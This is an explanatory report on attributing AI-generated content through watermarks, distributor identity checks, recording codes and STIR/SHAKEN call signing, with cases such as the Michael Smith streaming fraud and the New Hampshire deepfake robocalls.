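Less AI content would carry watermarks without pressure from governments. Fábrega and colleagues note that marking goes against providers' commercial interests, and cite reports that OpenAI held back a text watermark in 2024 partly because it might reduce use of ChatGPT. Kherraz expects some small countries to attract AI companies by not requiring marks, as the Bahamas did with cryptocurrency firms. He would prefer cameras and microphones to sign genuine recordings at the moment of capture. Unsigned material would then be suspect, however it was made.

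Developers can build a mark into a model's weights so that it appears in the output whoever runs the model. Puccetti recommends this for open-weight models. In tests by Dao and colleagues, one such scheme, GaussMark, was detectable in 99.4% of unedited 1,000-token texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. But people who have the weights can also retrain them, and people will still have copies of older, unmarked models.

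### Measuring a platform instead of an item

Susser and colleagues accept most of these criticisms, so they prefer to use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a whole platform carries, much as wastewater testing tracks disease in a population. A watermark can still work for this when it is too weak to judge whether a single item is synthetic.

The statistics support them. Let t be the share of marked items that the detector finds, f the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags, and r the share of all items that it flags. The share of marked items on the platform is then

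s = (r − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector finds only 30% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 6.8% of a random sample of 100,000 posts, then s, the share of posts that are marked, is (6.8 − 1) / (30 − 1), or 20%. The sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way, even though the detector missed 70% of the marked posts.

Susser and colleagues also expect less evasion under this approach. A musician who uploads AI songs has a reason to remove the mark if the streaming service might withhold payment, but not if the service only publishes a percentage for each genre. This holds only if musicians believe the service will use the mark for nothing else. But providers use one mark for all purposes, and the detector that measures the share of AI songs in a genre can also identify individual songs.

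The estimate is also sensitive to errors in t and f. If editing has reduced t to 17% and the analyst still assumes 30%, the estimate falls from 20% to 11%. Errors in f can also mislead. Dao and colleagues found that a SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code. An analyst who used that detector and assumed a 1% error rate and perfect detection of marked items would conclude that about a third of the code on a site was synthetic, even if people had written all of it. Three months before these results were published, Susser and colleagues had described watermark detection as largely calibrated by construction, since the designers control both the marking and the test. The results make that hard to accept for every scheme.

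An error that large might raise suspicion, but slow drift is harder to notice. The same detector's error rate rose fastest as the gap in years grew between the texts used to calibrate it and the texts it tested. A platform could therefore report a steady rise in AI content that was partly a change in how people write. It would need to recheck f regularly on recent text known to be human, which is getting harder to find.

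Coverage also limits the estimate, because each provider's detector measures only that provider's output, and content from unmarked models isn't counted. Susser and colleagues reply that a few large companies produce most synthetic content, so their marks would capture most of it. This argument is reasonable for a university estimating how much of its students' coursework is AI-written. It works less well for fraud, because fraudsters have the strongest reason to use an unmarked model. Outsiders also need a representative sample, which usually requires the platform's cooperation.

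Watermarks can therefore still be useful for estimating how much content is synthetic, which is probably the best use for weak watermarks in text. But such an estimate doesn't show who made a particular item. If the video site learned that 20% of its uploads were synthetic, it might change its recommendations or its payment rules, but that would not help the shareholders find the fraudster.

### What a found or missing mark is worth

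Interpreting a detector's result for a single item also requires an estimate of how likely AI use was before the test. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 texts come from one marked chatbot, 200 from other AI systems and 600 from people. If the detector flags 80% of the chatbot's texts and 1% of the rest, it will flag 160 of the chatbot's texts and 8 others. A flagged text then has a 95% chance (160 in 168) of coming from the chatbot.

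The detector finds no watermark in the remaining 832 texts, of which 40 come from the chatbot and 198 from other AI systems. A missing watermark therefore reduces the chance that this chatbot was involved from 20% to about 5%, but the chance that any AI was involved falls only from 40% to 29%.

The numbers change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Chatbot's share of texts | Marked texts found | False positives | Chance it was the chatbot if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
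|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 20% | 80% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 20% | 17% | 1% | 81% | 17% |
| Chatbot use is rare | 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Chatbot use is rare and the key is unlucky | 2% | 80% | 2% | 45% | 0.4% |

After moderate editing, a missing mark is almost worthless as evidence of innocence, because it only lowers the investigator's estimate from 20% to 17%. When few people use the chatbot, a found mark is weak evidence of guilt. The last row is plausible, because Dao and colleagues found keys with more than twice the advertised false-positive rate in their reconstruction of textGrain. A teacher who acted on every flag in that situation would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones.

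A provider can make accidental matches very rare by setting a stricter threshold, but the test will then miss more marked texts. A stricter threshold does not protect against forgery, because an altered copy of a marked text can pass a strict test as easily as the original. The calculation does not include forged marks, so an investigator should add the chance of forgery wherever someone had a motive to frame the suspect.

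Even a genuine mark may have an innocent explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could leave an AI mark on the text. Translation is the most likely to do this. If the engineering company had Claude translate its real warning about the fraud into Spanish, the warning could test positive while the fraudster's page, written with an unmarked model, tested negative.

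## How does attribution through distributors work?

Attribution through distributors relies on account records. These make the company's translated warning easy to tell apart from the fraudster's page, because the company rents its web space under its own name and pays from a business bank account, while the fraudster rents from a different host under a different name.

Suppose a law required the video site in the invented case to identify its uploaders. Before the fraudster could post anything, the site would ask for a name, an address and an identity document, and check them against an official register or a bank record. It would then open an account and attach the account number to every video the fraudster uploaded. The number wouldn't need to be visible to viewers or contain a name. The site would also have to keep the customer file and the upload log long enough to handle complaints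 made months later.

Tracing starts when someone, such as a shareholder, reports the video. The site looks up the account number and then the customer file. If the customer is an advertising agency that uploads for its own clients, the file names only the agency, and the investigator has to ask the agency who the client was. Telephone companies trace calls the same way, from each company back to the previous one. The site can then remove the video, withhold the advertising money or close the account, and in some systems an issuing body can withdraw a code. A regulator can fine the fraudster, or the site if it never checked the customer's identity.

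The process can fail at any step. If checking, labelling, record-keeping, tracing and enforcement each worked nine times in ten, independently, the whole process would work 59% of the time. The rate is probably lower for fraudsters, because the customers it is most important to trace are also the most likely to give a false name. But some consequences don't require a real name, such as the site withholding a fraudster's advertising income.

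### Kraakman's four conditions

Lawyers were asking when to make go-betweens do this kind of work long before the internet. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should hold people liable for wrongdoing that they did not commit but might have prevented. His gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, a company will struggle to sell fraudulent shares if no accountant will sign its accounts. Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability is likely to succeed only under four conditions:

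1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties against the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other services they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

For online content, the third condition is usually the hardest to meet. If one video site requires a passport and a rival does not, fraudsters will use the rival, and the first site's honest users will have handed over their passports with little benefit. An accountant's signature avoids this problem because the law requires it and only licensed people can give it.

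The second condition is more disputed. American courts and legislatures have largely spared online platforms from liability, partly on the theory that market pressure gives platforms enough reason to police bad actors. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) challenges that theory. A marketplace that takes a share of every sale also earns money from dishonest sellers, at least until buyers notice the dishonesty.

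*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies the idea to businesses that carry, host or index other people's content, and credits them with letting American lawmakers curb the worst online harms with light regulation. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) objects that this tradition looks only at the misconduct of the people subject to gatekeeping and neglects their rights to free speech and privacy. Kraakman's four conditions are still a good test of whether gatekeeping works, for music as well as for caller ID, domain names and card payments. But a scheme could meet them all and still be a bad idea for the reasons Laidlaw gives.

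### Two laws that already require checks

The EU and the United States both require online marketplaces to identify their sellers. The EU's rule is Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024. The American one is the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023.

| | Article 30 (EU) | INFORM Consumers Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Online marketplaces, except most firms with under 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover or assets | Online marketplaces |
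| Whom they check | Every business selling goods or services to consumers in the EU | Sellers with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months |
| What they collect | Name, address, telephone, email, identity document or electronic ID, payment account, any trade register number, and a promise to sell only what EU law allows | Name, bank account, tax number, email and telephone; from a business, also a representative's government ID or an official document with its name and address |
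| When | Before the seller can trade | Within 10 days of the seller passing the threshold |
| What buyers can see | The seller's contact details, register number and promise | Name, address and contact details of sellers with at least $20,000 a year, with some exceptions for people selling from home |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | More than $50,000 per violation |

An American seller has to reach both thresholds before the duty applies, so someone who sells 199 fake watches at $300 each can take in $59,700 without triggering it. The EU has no minimum number of sales, but Article 30 covers only people acting in the course of business, so it exempts someone selling things from their attic.

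Both laws limit how much work a marketplace has to do, which helps with Kraakman's fourth condition. Under Article 30, the marketplace must make its "best efforts" to assess a seller's details, using free official databases or documents requested from the seller. It must suspend a seller who fails to correct details that look wrong. It keeps the records for six months after the contract ends and then deletes them, which leaves little time for a slow investigation.

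Neither law would have required the video site to identify the fraudster. The INFORM Act covers only tangible goods. Article 30 includes services, but only on platforms where consumers can make contracts with sellers, and the fraudster takes the shareholders' fees on a separate website. Most musicians are probably outside both laws, because a listener's contract is with the streaming service, not the musician. Identity checks in recorded music therefore depend mainly on contracts between companies and a system of codes that the record industry built for another purpose.

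### What is in a recording code

The International Standard Recording Code, or ISRC, identifies one version of one recording. The Beatles' "Yesterday" has the code GBAYE6500521, and Elvis Presley's version has a different one, as The MLC's *Know Your Identifiers* explains. (The MLC, or Mechanical Licensing Collective, collects streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers in the United States.)

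The first five characters, GBAYE, are the prefix, which a national agency issues to a registrant, usually a record company or an artist. The next two digits, 65, are the year of reference. The last five, 00521, are the designation, which the registrant chooses, normally in sequence. One prefix is enough for 100,000 recordings a year.

IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, runs the ISRC system worldwide. According to its *International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) Handbook* (2021), the year in a code is the year someone assigned the code, which may differ from the year of the recording. The code for "Yesterday" is an exception. Its 65 matches the year the Beatles recorded the song, but nobody assigned the code in 1965 because the standard dates from 1986.

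The prefix is just as easy to misread. Its first two letters used to stand for a country and the other three characters for the registrant, but new prefixes are no longer divided this way. A small artist might now receive a prefix with only the designations 23800 to 23899, leaving the rest for other people. The code also stays the same when the recording changes owner. If a label sold its catalogue ten years ago, every track would still carry its prefix, and an investigator who relied on the prefix would ask the wrong company.

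ISRC agencies check registrants only lightly. Under IFPI's *Guidelines for ISRC Agencies* (2015), an applicant must supply a name, an address, a telephone number, an email address and a statement that they own rights in recordings. The agency checks that the form is complete, that the applicant has applied to the right country's agency and that they do not already hold a prefix. The guidelines do not require an identity document or proof of ownership. Agencies are supposed to keep the applicant's details in case someone needs to follow up an anomaly, so an ISRC can help trace a registrant, but only through the details the applicant supplied.

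### Who holds the prefix

Many musicians never apply for a prefix. They upload a song to a distributor, a company that delivers music to the streaming services, and the distributor assigns the code as part of the service. IFPI calls such a company an ISRC Manager. It must obtain a prefix specifically for this role, and it may assign a code only on the client's instructions, after the client confirms that the recording doesn't already have one.

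If the fraudster released a song this way, the prefix would therefore lead to the distributor, as it would for many of the distributor's other customers. Only the distributor's files could connect the song to the fraudster, but an investigator could use the code to find out whose files to request, much as a plain watermark shows which AI company to approach. The identification would be only as reliable as the check the distributor made when the fraudster opened the account.

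Under the June 2026 reform, IFPI and SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties for performers and labels in the United States, also let small labels and self-releasing artists register a single recording online and get a code immediately. According to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundExchange and IFPI introduce automatic ISRC assignment for individual recordings*, the system first searches its database for an existing code, so that one recording doesn't end up with two. It then adds the new code to the same database, which anyone can search and which holds more than 150 million codes.

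Automatic assignment should improve the records by storing the details centrally from the start. Under the older method, registrants build their own codes and keep the details themselves, perhaps in a spreadsheet that may be lost if a label closes. But the check advertised with automatic assignment is for duplicate recordings, not false identities, and faster registration is also convenient for spammers.

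Even a perfect database would not prove who made a recording. IFPI's *Using ISRC* requires registrants to keep the main artist, title and version, duration, type of recording and publication date for each code. The artist's name can be invented, and no field records whether a person sang. Anyone can type the twelve-character code, which lacks the cryptographic signature that protects Content Credentials. IFPI recommends tying the code more firmly to the sound with a watermark or fingerprint where possible, so a recording could carry its registrant code in the same kind of hidden mark that AI companies use.

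The music business does identify people through a system called Interested Party Information, which gives each songwriter or publisher a private number for the legal person and a public number for each name they use. The MLC gives the example of Prince, who would have one private number and separate public ones for "Prince" and "Prince Rogers Nelson". This is closer to what is needed for attribution, because the public can see a pseudonym while the royalty bodies know whom to pay. However, the numbers cover songs and their writers, and the MLC does not require one to join or register a song.

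Books have a similar system with the same weakness. A 13-digit ISBN contains a registrant element that identifies the publisher, such as 14 for Penguin. Authors who publish a paperback through Amazon can take a free ISBN, but its registrant element identifies Amazon, and only Amazon's files identify the author. Kindle books don't need an ISBN.

### AI music at a streaming service

The record industry designed the ISRC when making a recording took musicians and studio time. In the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, more than half of all new music on its busiest days. The ISRC system won't run out of codes, because the format allows more than 31 million prefixes, but at one code per track these uploads would use up a single prefix's yearly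 allowance in about 27 hours. Playing one day's tracks at three minutes each would take 4,500 hours, so nobody can check them all by ear.

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. By those figures, fake plays of AI songs were at most about 2.6% of all streams on the service. Most streaming services pool their subscription income and divide it according to plays, so a fraudster can upload songs, have software play them and collect money that would have gone to other musicians. Deezer licenses its AI detector to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the problem.

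Deezer identifies the songs by their sound, without using the codes, and doesn't need the uploader's name to act on them. Its detector looks for traces that popular generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio, so it doesn't depend on those companies adding a watermark. Deezer labels the songs it finds and leaves them out of its recommendations, and it excludes fake plays from royalties whether or not the music is AI-made. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI songs that someone had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported.

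It also doesn't require a complaint, which matters because listeners seem to notice very little AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The two groups are different, so the figures don't show how many people were wrong. Still, a system that relied on listeners to report AI songs would probably miss most of them.

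### The case of Michael Smith

The first American prosecution for this kind of fraud ended in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith, from North Carolina, bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and had bots stream them billions of times. The indictment dates the scheme from 2017 to 2024.

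AI Musicpreneur (2026) reports that the operation used 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those roughly 661,000 daily plays would earn $1.2 million a year. The number of accounts evidently varied, since *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports up to 10,000 at a time.

AI let Smith build a catalogue large enough to spread his plays across many songs. Prosecutors said the services would have noticed an abnormal number of plays for any one song, The Washington Times (2026) reported. With 200,000 songs, 661,000 daily plays come to about three per song, which looks like an obscure musician's audience. The indictment lists invented artists such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Event.

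A watermark in the songs might have raised suspicion earlier, because the services could have seen that one customer had uploaded an implausible amount of AI music. It would not have proved the crime, because the fraud consisted of fake listening.

Identity records helped more, though slowly. Smith could hide his bots behind false accounts, but to collect royalties he had to be someone the industry could pay. Streaming services questioned him when they noticed suspicious activity, and he lied to them, according to a prosecutor quoted by Law360 and cited by Cooke (2026) in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. AI Musicpreneur credits the MLC with stopping his payments and flagging the fraud in early 2023, about six years after it began.

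Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years. Smith also agreed to forfeit the roughly $8 million he had made. Attribution through distributors therefore produced a name, a conviction and a forfeiture order, which no watermark could have done. But it prevented very little, because the companies had known who he was for years before they found out what he was doing.

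### Checks, blocklists and declarations

Cooke lists know-your-customer processes at distributors and streaming services among the industry's defences against fraud. Distributors are the natural place for these checks because a self-releasing musician usually has to deliver songs to Spotify through a company such as DistroKid or TuneCore. Checking each customer once is far cheaper than examining every song, so Kraakman's fourth condition looks fairly easy to meet.

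His first condition also seems to hold. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, a group of distributors and streaming services, told the judge in Smith's case that people attempt streaming fraud partly because they see little legal risk in it. The risk probably is low, since there has been only one American conviction so far.

A distributor charges its customers an annual fee or a share of their royalties, so a spammer with 10,000 songs may be a good customer. In 2024 Spotify began to change this by charging labels and distributors about €10 for each track on which it found flagrant artificial streaming. A customer with a thousand such tracks would cost the distributor €10,000, which is hundreds of times a typical annual fee. The distributor can try to pass the charge on, but this works only if it knows who the customer is and the customer can pay. Spotify imposed the charge by contract, without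 any new law, which is some evidence for the view that Spier and Van Loo dispute.

Reliability is the weak point, because a fraudster expelled by one distributor can apply to another. The industry set up the alliance in 2023 partly so that members could share information about suspected fraudsters. If a distributor accepts any email address, though, a fraudster on a shared blocklist can come back with a new address. A list of checked identity documents or bank accounts is harder to get around, although a fraudster can still pay someone else to open the account or find a distributor outside the alliance.

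Shared lists also make mistakes more harmful. Cooke notes that some companies sell stream manipulation as a service. A musician might hire one thinking it does ordinary promotion, or a malicious rival could buy fake plays for someone else's song. As with a forged watermark, the evidence would then point to an innocent person, even though the distributor had identified them correctly. If the distributor put that musician on a shared list, every member might turn them away at once.

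The services have also begun to ask for declarations about AI, which reach them through distributors, as the codes do. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would show AI credits based on a standard from DDEX, the body whose message formats already carry ISRCs between music companies. The artist tells the distributor whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production, and the distributor passes this on. Spotify said that it would not rank a song lower for having such a credit, which removes one reason to lie. It also said that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous year, and few of those uploaders would probably have filled in the credits honestly.

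Since 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic scenes that they altered or generated with AI. Amazon's rule for self-published books, from September 2023, requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about work they wrote themselves and edited with AI. Amazon did not show these disclosures to readers when it introduced the rule. In the same month, it limited authors to three new titles a day. This limit restrains even spammers who lie about using AI, provided that Amazon can stop them from opening several accounts.

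## What does telephone caller ID show?

Unlike music distributors, American telephone companies must by law know their customers, sign the calls they put on the network and help investigators trace those calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large companies to sign calls since June 2021, so there are more than five years of results to examine.

These duties are a response to spoofing, which means making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Internet telephone services often let callers choose the number shown. A company with fifty outgoing lines may legitimately want every call to show its main number. But the fraudster in the invented case could use the same feature to make the automated calls seem to come from the engineering company's switchboard.

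### How a telephone company signs a call

The signing system is known as STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, also explains how it works. Suppose the fraudster has an account with a small internet telephone company. Each call then goes through four steps:

1. The fraudster's telephone company makes a short record of the number to be shown, the number called, the time, and a grade of A, B or C for how well it knows the caller. The standards call this grade an attestation.
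2. The company signs the record with a private key and sends it with the call, along with the address of the matching public key.
3. The companies that carry the call across the country pass the record on.
4. The shareholder's telephone company uses the public key to check the signature. It can then take the grade into account when it decides whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

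If anyone alters the number or the grade on the way, the signature no longer matches. Copying the record onto a different call doesn't work either, because the called number and the time would be wrong. But the signature proves only which company made the statement, and a careless or dishonest company can sign a false one.

| Attestation | What the signing company claims | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
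| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number shown | A business calls from a number that the same telephone company assigned to it |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | A business gets its numbers from one company and makes its calls through another |
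| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call arrives from abroad |

The grades don't depend on what the caller says. A dentist's recorded reminder and a cloned voice falsely announcing compensation can both get an A. If the fraudster rented a number under a real name and let that number show, the telephone company would be right to grade the calls A.

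An attestation is therefore the same kind of evidence as the video site's customer file, except that it doesn't include the customer's name, so an investigator still has to ask the signing company for it. The record has a field for a code that can stand for a customer or group of customers, much like an account number in a watermark. Telephone companies fill in this field as they like, and the FCC has asked whether to standardise it.

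### Who may sign, and who can stop them

The telephone industry set up the STI Governance Authority to make the rules for signing calls. A contractor, iconectiv, applies the rules and gives each approved telephone company a token. The company shows its token to one of 11 certification authorities, which issues the certificate needed to sign. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token should eventually be unable to sign calls.

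To get a token, a telephone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company number and a filing in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC complains that nobody has to assess whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

The Robocall Mitigation Database is a harsher control than call signing. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings, in which telephone companies describe their business and their plans for preventing illegal calls. A telephone company may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removal cuts a company off from the American network even if it signs its calls.

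Removal takes time, however. The FCC warned the company Belthrough about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and made an initial finding against it in February 2026. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), Belthrough never reported the results of any investigation and kept transmitting suspected illegal robocalls, some of them impersonating banks and internet companies. The FCC issued its final order in March, six months after the warning.

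Companies rarely lose the right to sign because they have signed falsely. STI-GA (2026), the Governance Authority's report on 2025, counts more than 1,900 approved companies. During the year iconectiv revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, and later restored 60 of these. Only seven companies faced revocation because the FCC had deleted their database filings, although the FCC had moved to remove more than 2,000 filings in December 2024. Few of the companies with those filings held tokens, and some that did had a second valid filing or quickly corrected the first.

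The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over fees or missing data. It had raised complaints about false attestations with some companies, which then corrected the problem. The threat of revocation may therefore have some effect, but a company can apparently sign falsely until someone complains, then fix the problem and keep its token.

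### Tracing a call back

The Industry Traceback Group, which telephone companies run under FCC oversight, traces suspicious calls to their source. It asks the company that delivered a call which company it came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the company that put the call on the network. Every company in the path has to answer fully and promptly.

A signature can shorten a traceback because it immediately identifies the company that signed the call. STI-GA credits signing with making tracebacks faster, though it has an interest in the system's reputation. But ZipDX, a conferencing company that often sends the FCC analyses of robocalls, found that the originating company had signed the call in only about 65% of tracebacks.

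A traceback leads to a telephone company, whose customer file should identify the caller. But the customer may be a reseller, whose own customers may also be resellers. Each reseller adds another file to request and another chance that a file is false.

### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

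Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. He paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording with an AI voice tool. Life Corporation, a Texas company that places automated calls for clients, sent out the message, and its telephone company, Lingo Telecom, put the calls on the network.

The FCC found that Lingo had given 3,978 of these calls an A-level attestation. Lingo had not verified that its customer had any right to Sullivan's number, and had relied on the customer's assurance that it was associated with the numbers it used. The signatures were genuine, so every company further along could confirm that Lingo had made the attestation, but the attestation was false.

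Tracing worked much better than the attestation. The Industry Traceback Group followed the calls to Lingo, which identified Life Corporation as its customer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named both companies. The public learned Kramer's name later that month, after Carpenter told NBC News that Kramer had hired him. Kramer then admitted it and claimed he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

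Pindrop, a voice-security company, also analysed the recording and concluded that it had probably come from a tool made by ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account responsible. That account led towards Carpenter, the magician who had made the recording but had not sent it to anyone's telephone. Even a perfect watermark containing an account number would have identified Carpenter, whereas the telephone records led towards the person who had paid for the calls.

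The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo and settled for $1 million in August 2024, or about $250 for each falsely graded call. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month, and he said he would not pay. New Hampshire charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. Nobody disputed that Kramer had arranged the calls, so the prosecution did not fail for lack of attribution.

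In its settlement, Lingo agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists what Lingo must now obtain:

- the customer's legal name and place of formation, with supporting records
- recent proof that the business is in good standing
- a federal employer number or business registration number, if it has one
- a physical address and an active telephone number, with supporting records
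- the type of business, confirmed by a website, social media page or shop
- the name of a person authorised to act for the customer.

These checks might not have stopped the New Hampshire calls. Life Corporation was a real business with a real address, and Kramer was its client, not Lingo's. A more relevant term of the settlement is Lingo's promise to give an A only when it had itself assigned the number to the caller. Under that rule, Lingo could not have given an A to calls showing Sullivan's number, though they might still have gone through with a B.

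### How many calls arrive signed

Most figures on signing come from companies that sell call-screening products, and the FCC relies on these figures. One of these companies, TransNexus, measures the calls that hundreds of telephone companies receive from others. The FCC cites TransNexus' finding that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. The share has since risen to 48.8% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) and 54.8%, the highest so far, in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), so almost half of these calls still arrive without attestation.

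The average combines very different rates for large and small companies. TNS (2026), a report by another vendor, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers in 2025 was signed, mostly with an A. Between smaller companies, which fraudsters are free to choose, the figure was 17.5%.

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. A call that crosses an older network loses its signed record, much as a picture loses its signed metadata in a screenshot. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* lists eight organisations that named this as a weakness when they commented on how well the system works for an FCC report to Congress. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately routed over older networks to remove the signature.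 The FCC has proposed banning such routing whenever a modern route exists.

### What an A is worth

An A grade is weak evidence that a call is honest. Numeracle, an identity company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. Not all of those grades were wrong, because a fraudster who uses a properly assigned number can qualify for an A.

The American Bankers Association looked at a narrower group of 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half had an A or a B. Every A on these calls was false, but a B could have been correct, because a phone company that gives a B makes no claim about the number.

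Invalid numbers provide the clearest test of the grades, because no customer can have a right to use them. In TNS data from the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from such numbers, while other companies gave an A to 57%. False grades are far more common outside the largest carriers, but they are not confined to a few criminal companies.

The FCC blames dishonest companies first, but it also blames the standard, which lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number. Lingo accepted its customer's word, which shows how little proof a company could decide to require.

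The companies with the highest proportions of robocalls give most of the calls they sign the top grade, A. In June 2026, the ten worst companies in TransNexus' data gave an A to 97.4% of the calls they signed. In August, the ten worst gave an A to 71% and a C to another 27%. This may not be an improvement, because TransNexus ranks the companies again each month and the ten may have changed.

The grades still give some indication of which calls are robocalls. In August, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B calls and 7.8% of C calls, so a C call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A call. But A calls were so much more common that they made up about two-fifths of the graded robocalls. A telephone company would let all of those through if it trusted every A, and would mostly block calls that were not robocalls if it blocked every C.

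Convo provides sign-language interpreters for deaf people's telephone calls. Its telephone company planned to give Convo users' calls a C, and Convo told the FCC that other companies might then block the calls or label them as spam. Convo's users are identified and registered, but the grading system has no suitable grade for a service that calls on someone else's behalf. A crude reading of the evidence can harm people who have done nothing wrong, as it can when a watermark flags a translated press release.

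### The checks the FCC proposed in 2026

FCC rules already require originating companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing their customers, but do not specify what a company has to ask them. On 30 April 2026 the FCC sought comment on a minimum list of details to collect from new and renewing customers: a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another telephone number. High-volume callers would also have to state the purpose of their calls and the internet address they call from. Telephone companies would verify the details and keep them for four years after the customer left. The FCC also asked how to limit the privacy risks of collecting this much information.

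The FCC also proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call that results from a failure to know a customer. It prefers this to a fine per customer, which would cost a company the same whether the customer made ten illegal calls or ten million.

The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, had suggested letting telephone companies rely on checks that another company had already made. The FCC declined for the time being, reasoning that such "KYC portability" could open a loophole and that complying with it might be as difficult as doing the checks. Portability would spread approvals between companies, unlike the music distributors' shared lists of suspected fraudsters, which spread refusals. A fraudster who got past the laxest telephone company could then use its approval at all the others. Without portability, however, honest customers have to hand over the same documents each time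 they change companies.

On 20 May the FCC proposed rules for telephone companies that pass calls to one another. A company would have to learn far more about each "upstream" company that sends it calls directly, including its bank, its real address, its owners and leaders, and whether anyone else had refused to serve it. It would have to speak to at least one owner or manager and look for warning signs, such as a website that uses stock photographs instead of pictures of its staff. It would then monitor the calls and refuse service if the evidence pointed to illegal traffic. An outside firm could do the work, but the telephone company would remain responsible for it.

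Checking telephone companies is a much smaller job than checking callers. The United States had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, but the database listed fewer than 11,000 telephone companies in April 2026. Checking companies also addresses fraud by callers who own one. The bankers' association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States because the callers set up their own American telephone companies, then connect anyone who answers to a call centre abroad. A fraudster's company is useless as a check on its customers, so only the next company to carry the call can question where it came from.

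The May proposal would tighten the grades as well. A company could give an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. If another company had assigned the number and the call came through a reseller, a certificate from the assigning company could serve as proof. Telephone companies would have to block most unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet networks. The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants for tokens and act on evidence of false signing, possibly within ten business days.

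The proposed base fines are $2,500 per call for failing to check an upstream company and $1,000 per call for a false attestation. At those rates, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost it about $4 million for the false attestations alone, four times what it paid. The fines for failing to know its customer would have been almost $10 million. These sums would worry an established company like Lingo more than a shell company with no assets, which can close and reopen under another name.

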